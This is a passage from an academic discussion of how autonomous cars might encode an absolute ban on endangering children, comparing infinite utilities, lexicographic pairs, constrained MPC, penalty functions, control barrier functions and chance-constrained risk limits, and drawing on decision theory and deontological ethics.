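Expected utility theory is based on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, finite utilities can represent them, and the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Infinite utilities conflict with one of these axioms, continuity.

From best to worst, the car could pass the vans without delay, arrive 60 seconds late, or hit a child. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. If a child's life is valued at 2.4 billion seconds of delay, that gamble has a 1 in 40 million chance of hitting the child. With an infinite penalty, no such gamble exists, because any chance of hitting the child makes the gamble infinitely worse than the delay, while a zero chance makes it better.

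Whether this matters depends on the reasons for accepting continuity. Its defenders usually appeal to what people do. Somebody who says that no chance of dying is worth ten dollars will still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, and so seems to accept a small chance of death for a small gain. Likewise, anyone who sends a car into traffic for convenience accepts some chance that it will kill a person. Smith replies that the argument is circular because it assumes that crossing the street is equivalent to a lottery with the same chance of death, which is true only if expected utility theory is right about risk.

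Smith's reply seems sound. An absolute prohibition is the claim that saving a minute never justifies any chance of a strike, however small, and it would be odd to refute that claim by citing an axiom that denies it. However, drivers' behaviour is evidence that few people hold such a prohibition in its strictest form.

Infinite utility also violates a second axiom, independence, which is harder to defend. Independence says that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same way with a third. A 60-second wait is better than a 120-second wait. But if each comes with a 1 in 100 million chance of striking a child, both have an expected utility of −∞, so the car is indifferent between them. The rule "never endanger a child" doesn't require this indifference. The rule conflicts only with continuity, and independence fails because the rule is represented with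 a single number.

### Utilities in two parts

The obvious repair is to give each outcome a pair of utilities, one for the prohibition and one for everything else. The car calculates the expected value of each separately and compares options lexicographically, so the second utility matters only when options tie on the first. Smith notes that this form can represent preferences that violate continuity but satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence.

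For the vans, the first number is the negative of the expected number of children struck, and the second is the negative of the delay in seconds. This ignores a tiny correction for trips that end with a child being struck.

| Option | Two-part expected utility | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | (−0.0001, 0) | 4 |
| 30 km/h | (−0.00001, −4.8) | 3 |
| 15 km/h | (−0.000001, −16.8) | 2 |
| Wait | (−0.00000001, −60) | 1 |

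This method breaks the tie and ranks the options by risk. Smith's doctor must choose the safest drug, and two deaths count as worse than one. The method is also easy to program, since several languages already compare pairs of numbers this way.

Infinite values can also work if they come in different sizes. Hájek shows how to do this with the surreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers so that half of an infinite number ω is smaller than ω but larger than a sixth of it. If a strike is worth −ω, the 50 km/h option is worth −ω/10,000 and waiting is worth −ω/100,000,000 − 60, so waiting is the better option. For ordinary probabilities, this method gives the same ranking as the pairs. The two can differ for infinitely small probabilities, but a car's software doesn't need those. Lee-Stronach mentions another solution, the theory of relative utilities in Paul Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite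 Value* (2007), but chooses pairs because they are simpler to explain.

Under all of these repairs, the car still waits, because waiting has the lowest risk, whether the delay is a minute or a day. The second number matters only when two options have exactly the same expected number of strikes, which almost never happens with estimated probabilities. If one route has a risk of 1 in a million and another has a risk of 1.0001 in a million, the car will take the first even if it is an hour longer. No sensor or model could reliably tell those risks apart, so in practice the route depends on estimation error and not on the passengers' time.

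Lee-Stronach calls this the low risk problem, although the figures in his own example understate it. In the example, raising the speed limit is very likely to make pedestrians more careful, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they stay careless, with a disvalue of 1,000. If the limit stays as it is, the chance of carelessness is 45 per cent and the disvalue is 2. The expected losses in safety are 1 and 0.9, so the official must keep the limit. But anyone who cared only about pedestrians' expected losses would say the same. Defenders of the priority should be troubled that they would have to keep the limit even if the expected losses differed by a billionth and every passenger in the country wanted the change.

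### Is the prohibition at fault, or the model?

Several philosophers have taken these results as an argument against absolute priorities themselves. Colyvan, Cox and Steele make a milder claim in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, that decision theory fits some non-consequentialist theories less easily than others, though they are often listed among the critics.

Their account lets a non-consequentialist include the act that led to an outcome in the description of that outcome, and Smith adopts this approach. "A child dies because the car swerved into her" and "a child dies because the car could not stop" can then have different utilities, so a duty not to do something can enter the calculation as a feature of the outcome. Absolute priority is harder to represent. Smith cites them for the points that a priority over any number of equal small harms requires infinite disutility if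 utility is a single number, and that infinite values violate continuity. They also raise the concern that, whatever numbers are chosen, a model might pick out the right acts and still misrepresent why a deontologist thinks them right.

Lazar has a different objection, that their account never permits people to do less than the best, such as declining to make a large personal sacrifice. This is a serious gap in a theory of human duty. It matters less for the car, which has no interests of its own to protect, although its passengers do.

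Lee-Stronach and Smith reply to the critics that infinity was never part of the moral view. The official believes that pedestrians' lives come before passengers' satisfaction, but she has no opinion on how many times more important they are. The modeller supplied the answer "infinitely many". On Smith's reading, a headache matters morally only once appropriate precautions against loss of life are in place. A pair of numbers can express that without comparing the two harms on one scale, so the tie is a fault of using a single number.

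Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, gives another reason to keep the prohibition out of the scale of value. He argues that an advanced AI system made to act on a false claim about what is valuable will draw other false conclusions from it, so it is safer to give the system a separate duty and keep its estimates of value accurate. A car company could face a small version of this problem if its software recorded a strike as infinitely bad and somebody reused that figure to set the maintenance budget. Any measure that reduced the risk at all would then be worth any sum of money. Barrington's model is a pair like the one above, and it compares the expected weight of duties before expected value.

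The reply resolves the tie but only partly answers the low risk problem, as its defenders recognise. Lee-Stronach, Smith and Barrington each add a rule that excludes sufficiently small risks from the comparison, which changes what the prohibition forbids. Smith claims only that the critics have not yet proved their case, since his own framework may have unsolvable problems.

The repair also changes the prohibition. Lee-Stronach accepts that it does not help a theory that forbids a kind of act whatever the alternatives are, because being forbidden does not come in degrees. Comparing lexicographic pairs always yields a choice, so "never hit a child" becomes "hit as few children as possible". If a car is about to hit two children and could swerve into a third, the pairs are (−2, 0) for staying on course and (−1, 0) for swerving, so the car swerves. Many deontologists would forbid that, and the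 German ethics commission's ban on setting victims off against one another also counts against it. A programmer who wants the stricter rule can describe outcomes by the act that caused them, and count in the first number only the people whom the car steers into. The pairs become (0, 0) and (−1, 0), and the car holds its course and brakes. The programmer then has to count the two children it may hit either in the second number, where a large enough finite delay can outweigh them, or in a third number placed between the two.

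## Writing the prohibition as a constraint when the options cannot be listed

A planner can compare four ways of passing a row of vans, but it cannot compare every trajectory. Suppose it plans 3 seconds ahead in 30 steps and chooses from ten steering angles and ten accelerations at each step. Each step offers 100 combinations, so there are 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of commands. A computer that scored a trillion sequences every second would need 10⁴⁸ seconds to score them all, which is far longer than the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

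The prohibition shortens the list, which Kanwal and colleagues count as a computational advantage of rule-based ethics, but the list is still far too long. If the rule excluded half of the combinations at every step, about 10⁵¹ sequences would remain. Planners that work from a list therefore miss any good trajectory left off it. The alternative is to let steering and acceleration take any value within their limits and use calculus to search for a trajectory.

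### The full problem

Let x(k) be the car's state at step k, meaning its position, heading and speed, and let u(k) be its steering and acceleration commands at that step. Over N steps, the planner has to minimise

J = Σ ℓ(x(k), u(k)) + ℓ_f(x(N)), summed over k from 0 to N − 1,

subject to

- x(0) = the measured state (the starting point)
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) (the vehicle dynamics)
- u_min ≤ u(k) ≤ u_max (the actuator limits)
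- g(x(k)) ≤ 0 for every k from 1 to N (the prohibition)

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of a driving problem in much the same way, but with many ranked rules instead of one.

The function ℓ scores a single step, for example by the car's distance from its line and the sharpness of its steering. The function ℓ_f scores the state in which the plan ends, so that a plan that scores well for three seconds doesn't leave the car in a bad position. The dynamics f predict the next state from the present one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified car model as an example, in which a car with speed v and heading θ moves east at v·cos θ and north at v·sin θ. The function g is positive when the car breaks the rule. If the car must stay at least 1.5 m from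 a pedestrian at distance d, then g = 1.5 − d.

With 30 steps and two commands per step, the solver chooses 60 numbers. It starts from a guess, often the previous plan shifted by one step. It then computes the gradient of the cost function J, which is a list of 60 slopes, each showing how much J would change if one of the numbers changed slightly. The solver uses these slopes to move the numbers in a direction that lowers J, then computes the gradient again and repeats. Each round adjusts all 60 numbers together, so the solver doesn't have to try the 10⁶⁰ combinations.

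The prohibition changes the condition for stopping. Without it, the solver stops where every slope is zero. With it, the best plan may lie on the edge of the permitted set, where J still slopes downwards but only towards plans that break the rule. For a single inequality, the solver looks for a point where

slope of J + λ · slope of g = 0, with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is zero if the car isn't at the limit. Otherwise it is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. The multiplier therefore acts as a penalty on violating the prohibition, but nobody sets it in advance. The solver calculates the penalty that is just high enough to hold the car at the limit.

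### Why the encodings agree under certainty

The formula that Kanwal and colleagues use for rules has a standard counterpart in optimisation. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe add a function I to the cost J, where I is 0 for every trajectory that satisfies the constraint and infinite for every trajectory that violates it. Minimising J + I is the infinite-utility encoding with the sign reversed.

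Suppose J is finite for every trajectory and at least one trajectory is permitted. For permitted trajectories, I is zero, so J + I equals J and is finite. For forbidden trajectories, J + I is infinite, so none of them can minimise it. The trajectories that minimise J + I are therefore exactly those that minimise J under the constraint.

The proof assumes that we know for certain which trajectories break the rule and that at least one trajectory is permitted. If none is permitted, every trajectory has an infinite total, so they all tie, whereas the constrained problem is infeasible and its solver returns no plan.

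Even where the two encodings have the same answer, a solver that follows slopes cannot find it from the infinite one. The function I has zero slope inside the permitted set, jumps at the edge, and is infinite everywhere outside. A solver whose first guess breaks the rule gets no indication of which way to move, because I is infinite whether the plan breaks the rule by a centimetre or by ten metres. The inequality g ≤ 0 keeps that information, since g is small in the first case and large in the second.

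### Stopping within the visible road

The rule about stopping within the visible road gives a small example. With 10 m of clear road, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car's speed v must satisfy

0.3·v + v²/12 ≤ 10,

which allows at most 9.3 m/s, or about 33 km/h. The car would like to travel at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), and its cost is the square of the difference, (v − 13.9)². To keep the arithmetic short, the planner chooses only a speed.

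The cost falls as speed rises from 9.3 to 13.9 m/s, so the best permitted speed is 9.3 m/s. The slope of the cost there is 2 × (9.3 − 13.9) = −9.2, so the multiplier is 9.2. Raising the limit by 0.1 m/s would lower the cost by about 0.9. The multiplier depends on how the programmer writes the rule. If the limit were set in metres of stopping distance instead of metres per second, the multiplier would be about 5 per metre.

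The car drives at exactly 9.3 m/s, which leaves no safety margin. Laufer and colleagues observe that constraints can be weak as an ethical intervention because they give no reason to prefer one permitted choice to another. Here the rule forbids 9.31 m/s but has no effect on the choice between 9.3 and 7. That choice depends on the cost, which is lowest at the speed limit the rule sets. If the brakes are slightly worse than the programmer assumed, the car will break the rule every time the rule applies. A programmer who wants a margin has to put it into the inequality or add a cost for driving close to the limit.

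### When a finite price is enough

A programmer could instead leave every speed available and charge for the excess over 9.3 m/s. With a linear penalty of weight w, the planner minimises

(v − 13.9)² + w · max(0, v − 9.3).

Above the limit, each extra metre per second adds a penalty of w and saves at most 9.2, with the largest saving right at the limit. If w is 5, the car drives at 11.4 m/s. If w is 9.2 or more, exceeding the limit brings no net benefit. The penalty is then exact, meaning that the car drives at 9.3 m/s, as it would under the hard constraint.

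With a squared penalty, the planner minimises (v − 13.9)² + w · (v − 9.3)² for speeds above the limit. Setting the slope to zero gives an excess of

4.6 / (1 + w) m/s,

which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. The last column below gives the speed at which this car would hit a child standing 10 m ahead, if it reacted and braked as assumed.

| Weight w | Excess with linear penalty | Excess with squared penalty | Impact speed with squared penalty |
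|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 27 km/h |
| 5 | 2.1 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 15 km/h |
| 9.2 | 0 | 0.45 m/s | 11 km/h |
| 100 | 0 | 0.046 m/s | 4 km/h |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0046 m/s | 1 km/h |

The squared penalty fails because it is almost flat at the limit. The first millimetre per second of excess adds almost nothing to the penalty, while the car gains 9.2 per m/s, so it always does better by exceeding the limit slightly. Making the excess ten times smaller also makes the impact only about three times slower, because the energy left at the end of the braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

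Hajieghrary and colleagues prove the same contrast for a much larger class of convex problems. A linear penalty becomes exact at a finite weight, while a squared penalty is not exact at any finite weight if the multiplier is nonzero. They describe the threshold for one soft constraint in MPC as classical. The usual early source is Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*.

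Engineers often combine the two penalties. They write v ≤ 9.3 + ε, where ε ≥ 0 is a slack variable that measures the violation, and add a linear and a squared penalty on ε to the objective function. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the linear term keeps the penalty exact and the squared term discourages large violations. The slack variable also removes the sharp corner in the max function, which would cause problems for a solver that relies on slopes.

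An exact penalty is consistent with the earlier finding that any finite penalty can be outweighed once enough is at stake, because a weight is exact only while the multiplier stays below it, and the multiplier changes with the road. If the car can see only 5 m, its speed limit drops to 6.15 m/s and the multiplier rises to 15.5. A linear weight of 12, which is enough when the car can see 10 m, would then let it exceed the limit by 1.75 m/s.

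In this example the multiplier is largest when the car can see nothing and has to stand still, where it reaches 2 × 13.9 = 27.8. A weight of 30 therefore makes the car keep the rule at every visible distance, as if the rule were absolute. But suppose a colleague later makes the car brisker by multiplying its speed cost by four, and leaves the safety code unchanged. At 10 m the multiplier becomes 36.8, so the weight of 30 is no longer enough and the car passes at 10.15 m/s. A hard constraint would have held. The best practical argument for a hard constraint seems to be that, unlike an exact penalty, it stays absolute when somebody changes the rest of the program without recalculating a weight.

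The hard constraint has its own weakness, because sometimes no plan can satisfy it. Suppose a lorry pulls out and cuts the visible road from 10 m to 5 m while the car is travelling at 9.3 m/s. The car needs about half a second of full braking to slow to 6.15 m/s. Until then it breaks the rule whatever it does, so the problem is infeasible under a hard constraint. With a slack variable, the solver still produces a plan, which is to brake. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, mention the cruder remedy of deleting the constraint from part of the planning horizon until a solution appears. They warn that this can cause large violations and leaves the engineer no way to limit them.

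Softening constraints also has a drawback, even with an exact penalty. Much of MPC theory requires each plan to end in a set of states from which the controller can continue indefinitely. Zeilinger and colleagues show that if an engineer softens this requirement along with the others, the standard proof that the system settles at its target fails. Their scheme softens it only partly and keeps the actuator limits hard.

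### Why not a weight of a million?

Somebody who doesn't want to calculate multipliers might use a squared penalty with a very large weight w. With w = 1,000,000, the excess is only about 0.000005 m/s, which is too small to notice, but the answer is hard to compute.

If the car also chooses its distance y from the middle of the lane, with a cost of y², the total cost curves a million times more sharply with speed than with y. A simple solver moves downhill in steps proportional to the slope, and it has to keep those steps tiny to avoid overshooting back and forth along the steep direction. With steps small enough for speed, each round reduces the error in y by about a millionth. Halving that error takes roughly 700,000 rounds, but the car needs a new plan in a fraction of a second.

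Better solvers, such as Newton's method, measure the curvature and rescale the problem. They must then solve equations in which some coefficients are a million times larger than others, which can lose about six decimal digits of accuracy. A processor working with sixteen digits still has enough left, but one working with seven, as cheaper hardware often does, may have only one reliable digit.

Gerdes and Thornton described abrupt changes of command as the symptom of poor conditioning. In this example, the optimal speed with a weight of a million is as steady as the visible distance. An abrupt change would instead come from a solver that runs out of time and returns an unfinished answer, which may differ considerably from the previous unfinished answer.

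A linear penalty avoids most of this, because a weight of 30 gives the same result as a weight of a million. But *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that too small a linear term may lose exactness, and shows by example that a large one can also do harm.

There is also a workable version of the infinite penalty. Boyd and Vandenberghe replace the infinite step with a logarithmic barrier, which in the example means minimising

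(v − 13.9)² − (1/t) · log(9.3 − v).

The added term rises smoothly towards infinity as v approaches 9.3 m/s from below, so it has a slope everywhere in the permitted set. The car drives at 9.19 m/s with t = 1 and at 9.29 m/s with t = 10, and as t grows its speed gets arbitrarily close to 9.3 m/s without reaching it. The solver raises t in stages because starting with a large t would bring back the conditioning problem. The barrier is undefined above 9.3 m/s, so a preliminary calculation has to find a permitted starting point for the solver. If no permitted point exists, this method fails just as the hard constraint does.

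### Passing on the left or on the right

Limiting speed is an easy constraint because the permitted set is convex, which means that any weighted average of two permitted choices is also permitted. If 5 m/s and 9 m/s are both allowed, so is 7 m/s. Keeping away from a pedestrian is a harder constraint because the permitted set is not convex. The car may pass on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths goes through the pedestrian.

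A solver that follows slopes usually stays on the side where it started. If its first guess passes on the left, it finds the best way to pass on the left, even when passing on the right would be much better. This local solution may give the passengers a worse ride, but it still satisfies the prohibition.

Two pedestrians can cause a more serious failure. Suppose they stand 4 m apart in an open square, the car is 1.8 m wide, and it must leave 1.5 m beside each of them. The solver's first guess takes the car midway between them, which leaves only 1.1 m on each side. Moving the car 10 cm to the left adds 10 cm of clearance on one side and removes 10 cm on the other, so the total shortfall stays the same. Once the car has moved more than 40 cm, the total grows until the middle of the car is level with one of the pedestrians. With a linear penalty and a mild cost for leaving the centre, the solver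 therefore stays in the middle and breaks the rule by 40 cm on both sides. A path around the outside of both people would break no rule, but no penalty weight will get the solver there, because a larger weight also raises the penalty on the paths it would have to pass through on the way.

A hard constraint fails in a different way, because solvers commonly replace a complicated constraint with a straight-line approximation around the current guess. Here the approximations require the car to be both at least 40 cm to the left of the midpoint and at least 40 cm to the right of it, so the solver finds no permitted path, although one exists. The proof that the encodings agree applies to the best trajectory overall, so it does not guarantee that they agree when a solver fails to find that trajectory. Schoellig and colleagues likewise claim exactness for a linear penalty only in convex settings.

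The dynamics cause the same kind of problem, since v·cos θ is a nonlinear function of speed and heading. Hajieghrary and colleagues restrict their proofs to convex problems. For the car, they replace the dynamics with a linear approximation in each round of the solver, which makes the problem convex only near the current plan.

The usual approach is to use both levels of planning. The upper level lists the manoeuvres (pass to the left of everyone, pass to the right of everyone, stop), and the lower level solves a separate problem for each. If the manoeuvre is to pass on the left, the constraint on the car's sideways position is a simple limit, so the set of allowed positions is convex. The car then compares the three solutions, each from a problem that a solver handles well.

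### A constraint at every instant

A car can satisfy g ≤ 0 now and still have no way left to avoid a collision, as with the planner that checked only one second ahead. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety by an invariant set, a set of states that the car can always stay within. The planner can look for such a set by simulating ahead, or the programmer can work it out beforehand and write it as a control barrier function, a formula that lets the car check a single inequality at each instant.

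Let D be the distance to a stationary obstacle, and define

h = D − 0.3·v − v²/12.

This is the road left over after the car has reacted and braked to a halt, and the car has to keep it from falling below zero. A control barrier function limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive number that the programmer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly. When h is zero it may not fall at all, so the car never crosses from positive to negative. Since D shrinks at speed v, the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

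a ≤ (α·h − v) / (0.3 + v/6).

With α = 1 per second and a car at 9.3 m/s, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to obstacle | Spare road h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5.8 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | +0.4 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5.0 m/s² |

At 30 m, the constraint does not affect ordinary driving. At 20 m it lets the car accelerate only slightly, and at 15 m it requires the car to brake. Engineers often build this check as a safety filter, a separate component that receives the planner's command and changes it as little as possible. If the planner commands +1 m/s² at 15 m, the filter sends −2.3 m/s² instead.

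The calculation is fast because the inequality is linear in the command. Wang and colleagues note that, with steering added, the filter generally has to solve only a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear limits. A car's computer can do this in real time. This holds if the model treats time as continuous. If the filter instead checks the value that h will have at the next step, the problem is generally non-convex again. Real controllers work in steps, so the programmer has to allow for what can happen between checks. If the checks are a tenth of a second apart, a car at 9.3 m/s travels nearly a metre between them.

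Finding a valid h is the hard part, and Wang and colleagues say there is no universal formula. A plain distance rule such as h = D − 2 doesn't work as it stands because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain acceleration, so the inequality doesn't limit the acceleration the car commands. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) handles such rules with high-order barrier functions, which are built by differentiating h repeatedly until the command appears.

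The formula with the stopping distance is valid only if the car can brake as hard as the formula assumes. At h = 0 it requires braking of 6v/(v + 1.8), which stays below 6 m/s² at every speed. If rain cuts the available braking to 4 m/s², the car cannot meet that requirement above 3.6 m/s, and the filter has no permitted command to send. Xiao and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that the quadratic programs easily become infeasible once they include the car's physical limits.

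The other main ways to find an invariant set take more computation. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the forbidden states to find the largest set of states from which the car can obey the rule indefinitely. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a simulated car on a race track, the safe region shrank inward from the edges as speed rose. The method usually stores a value for every point on a grid. With 50 points in each dimension, a grid over the five numbers that describe their car holds about 300 million values, and adding a pedestrian's position raises this to nearly 800 billion. A control barrier function takes much less computation, but it usually covers only part of the largest safe set, so the filter forbids some safe manoeuvres.

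A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the whole set. At every step it searches for a plan that begins as close as possible to the planner's command, satisfies all the constraints, and ends in a small set of states the programmer has already shown to be safe, such as standing still off the carriageway. This is the constrained problem again, with the change to the command as the quantity to minimize. Because every accepted plan ends somewhere safe, a short planning horizon cannot lead the car into an unavoidable collision, provided the model of the car and everyone around it is right. If the next search runs out of time, the car can follow the rest of the previous plan.

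## Setting how much risk the prohibition allows

No model can predict with certainty whether a child is about to run out from behind a van. In the running example, even waiting carries a 1 in 100 million chance of a strike. A constraint that removed every action with some chance of a strike would therefore remove all four options, just as an infinite penalty made them all tie. The programmer has to set the highest chance of a strike that the car may accept.

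Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that an absolute rule can treat risk in only three ways. If it forbids any chance of a violation, it forbids nearly everything. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it forbids almost nothing, and the car may drive past the vans at 50 km/h. Otherwise somebody has to choose a probability limit between zero and one. Actions whose risk of a violation is above the limit are forbidden whatever their benefits, and those below it are judged by their consequences.

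### The same limit in both encodings

Suppose the limit is 1 in 50,000 per pass. In the infinite-utility encoding, the programmer drops every forbidden outcome whose probability is below the limit and then calculates expected utility as before. Passing at 50 km/h, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of a strike, still has an expected utility of −∞. The other three options now differ only in delay, so the car passes at 30 km/h.

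In the constraint encoding, the programmer writes a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation instead of forbidding every possible violation:

P(strike | action) ≤ 1/50,000.

This removes the 50 km/h option, and the fastest one left is again 30 km/h.

A million passes at 30 km/h still bring ten expected strikes. Passing at 15 km/h would bring one, but would delay passengers by a total of 12 million seconds, or about 139 days. The car therefore accepts nine more expected strikes to save 139 days of passenger time, which is about 15 days per child struck. A finite penalty of less than 1.33 million seconds per strike would lead to the same choice. Anyone who chose an absolute prohibition to avoid setting a value on a child's life has therefore still set a rather low one.

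The programmer can make risks below the limit count for more by keeping a finite penalty for strikes. If the penalty is 2.4 billion seconds, the 75-year value used earlier, passing at 30 km/h has an expected penalty of about 24,000 seconds, passing at 15 km/h about 2,400, and waiting 84. The car therefore waits, and the chance constraint only caps the risk that a very long delay could justify. Keeping a finite penalty is easier with a chance constraint than with a method that drops outcomes from the expected utility calculation, because dropping an outcome also drops its penalty.

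The encodings can also give different answers when the planner describes outcomes in more detail. Suppose ten vans stand along the street and the risk at 50 km/h is spread evenly over them. A planner that lists a strike at each van separately has ten outcomes with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each. All ten are below the limit, so it drops them and drives past at 50 km/h. The chance constraint gives the same answer however the planner lists the strikes, because it limits their total probability.

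Smith illustrates the problem with a pile of 10 million pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. Suppose an agent may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million. The agent may then give a friend a pill if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, but not if the ten count as one. If every harmless pill is also a separate outcome, all 10 million outcomes fall below the limit, leaving none to average. Lee-Stronach, in an earlier paper on moral priorities, tries to prevent this by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. At least one outcome then always remains, but Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change which risks the agent ignores.

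### Abnormal instead of improbable

Smith proposes ignoring a risk because it is abnormal, not because it is improbable. He calls this normic risk. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would require an explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills somebody on a short trip, something must explain it, such as a sudden loss of consciousness or tampered brakes. If someone picks a pill at random and it turns out to be poisoned, no special explanation is needed.

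Each outcome gets a degree of abnormality, with 0 for fully normal, and the agent may ignore outcomes above a chosen degree. The degree of "A or B" is the lower of the degrees of A and B, because explaining either one is enough. Dividing an outcome into parts makes each part less probable, but at least one part stays as normal as the whole. If the ten vans are alike, a strike at any particular van is as normal as a strike somewhere on the street, so a planner cannot justify ignoring the risk by considering each van separately.

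To apply this to the street, we have to decide whether it is normal for a child to run out. Smith says that somebody running out in front of the car could explain an accident on an ordinary drive. But under Austrian law, drivers must not trust children to follow the rules, which suggests that a child running out is normal on a street of parked vans. The car would then need to drive slowly enough that hitting a child would require some further explanation, such as failed brakes or an unusually fast child.

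That is close to the speed limit derived earlier from the gap beside the vans and the child's assumed speed. With a gap of 2 m, the car may drive at 29 km/h if it is normal for a child to hurry at 2 m/s but not to run at 3 m/s. Normic risk thus gives the programmer a reason to plan for some speeds and not others without estimating probabilities. However, many people would call a child running at 3 m/s normal.

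The proposal works less well for faults in the car itself. Suppose the detection software misses one pedestrian in a billion, at random. A miss would arguably need no more explanation than drawing the poisoned pill, and Smith rejects handing over a pill even if only one in a billion is poisoned. The proposal might therefore never allow a car with this software onto the road. It could also permit too much risk, since an outcome can be both probable and abnormal. Smith finds this troubling and leaves it for later work, though he notes that his theory permits people to ignore such a risk without obliging them to.

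### Permitted singly, forbidden together

Whether a chance constraint permits an action depends on how the planner divides up the actions, though not on how it lists each action's outcomes. The best-known statement of this problem is a case in Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006).

Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The shooter believes that killing a deliberate attacker is right and that killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, but cannot tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. If each skier has an independent probability p of being innocent, the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

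1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

If the limit is 10 per cent and p is 8 per cent, the shooter may shoot either skier but not both, because shooting both carries a risk of 15.4 per cent. Judging each shot separately would allow the shooter to kill both skiers with two bullets but forbid a good enough marksman from killing both with one, which would be strange.

A car has the same problem if it passes three rows of vans one after another. At 30 km/h each row carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is permitted, but the three together carry 3 in 100,000, which is over the limit. A planner that treats each row as a separate manoeuvre drives at 30 km/h throughout, while one that treats the whole street as a single manoeuvre has to pass two of the rows at 15 km/h. Yet the way the planner divides the street does not change the danger to the children at a given speed.

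Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" conditions exclude acts that interact, such as cutting two wires when cutting either one alone may defuse a bomb but cutting both sets it off. Driving past one row of vans does not interact in this way with driving past a separate row, so a limit on the total risk violates the principle.

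Huemer also argues that a limit on total risk would rule out any institution that makes many decisions. Courts that convicted only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the limit would still almost certainly exceed it over millions of trials. A fleet of cars would exceed it sooner. A million cars that each pass ten rows of vans a day make about 116 passes a second. Even if every car always waited, at a risk of 1 in 100 million per pass, the fleet would use up a total allowance of 1 in 50,000 in about 17 seconds.

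Giving each agent a separate total has odd results too. Huemer points out that a jury that had already convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would need stronger evidence in its next trial than a new jury would. Similarly, a used car would have to drive more slowly than a new car of the same model.

### A limit for each person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, who apply the limit to each person whose rights are at stake. Each skier's risk of being wronged is below the limit, so the shooter may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. Likewise, the car may pass any number of rows at 30 km/h, as long as no single child faces a risk above 1 in 50,000. This resembles the individual dose limit in the radiation rules that Goodall cites.

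The reply works for children on different streets, but not for a child who lives on this street and meets the same car repeatedly. If that child bears all the risk, the child's total risk exceeds the limit on the car's third pass at 30 km/h.

Huemer also objects that limiting the risk to each person can lead to endangering more people. In his example, a soldier can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If nobody may face a risk above 10 per cent, the soldier has to destroy the city.

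A car might have to choose between a street with one child, who would face a 1 in 49,000 risk of being struck, and a street outside a school, where 40 children would each face a risk of 1 in 51,000. The limit forbids the street with one child and permits the one outside the school, where the expected number of strikes is about 38 times as high. Adding a penalty for the total expected number of strikes would help if the car could slow down outside the school, but it could not make the car choose the safer street, because the constraint has already ruled that street out.

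### Deriving the limit

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive the limit from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. On a fair coin, a ticket that pays $2 for tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 for heads, even though the $1 ticket does better if the coin lands heads. The comparison needs only a ranking of outcomes, so it still works when some values are infinite.

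Tarsney applies the principle to somebody who has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise is the best possible outcome and breaking one is the worst. If the chance of a promise is 50 per cent or more, painting dominates going to the game. At 49 per cent it does not, because going to the game has a 51 per cent chance of being an enjoyable and permitted afternoon, and painting has only a 49 per cent chance of being at least as good.

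A limit of 50 per cent would let the car pass the vans at any speed. Tarsney accepts that this limit seems too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and he presents it as a minimum to which absolutists can add stricter principles. He notes that the limit can fall close to zero if the agent is uncertain enough about the value of everything else. But the limit then depends on how uncertain the agent is, so the argument still does not give the programmer a figure like 1 in 50,000.

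Tarsney's answer to the skier case is more useful. Under what he calls Minimalism, the limit applies to each choice, and a series of permitted choices needs no further test. Shooting both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices, because the shooter could have killed either one alone. Similarly, a car that can set its speed separately at each of the three rows of vans makes three choices, even if it plans the whole street at once, so it may pass all three at 30 km/h. If the shooter could only kill both skiers or neither, there would be one choice, and the limit would forbid the shot. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

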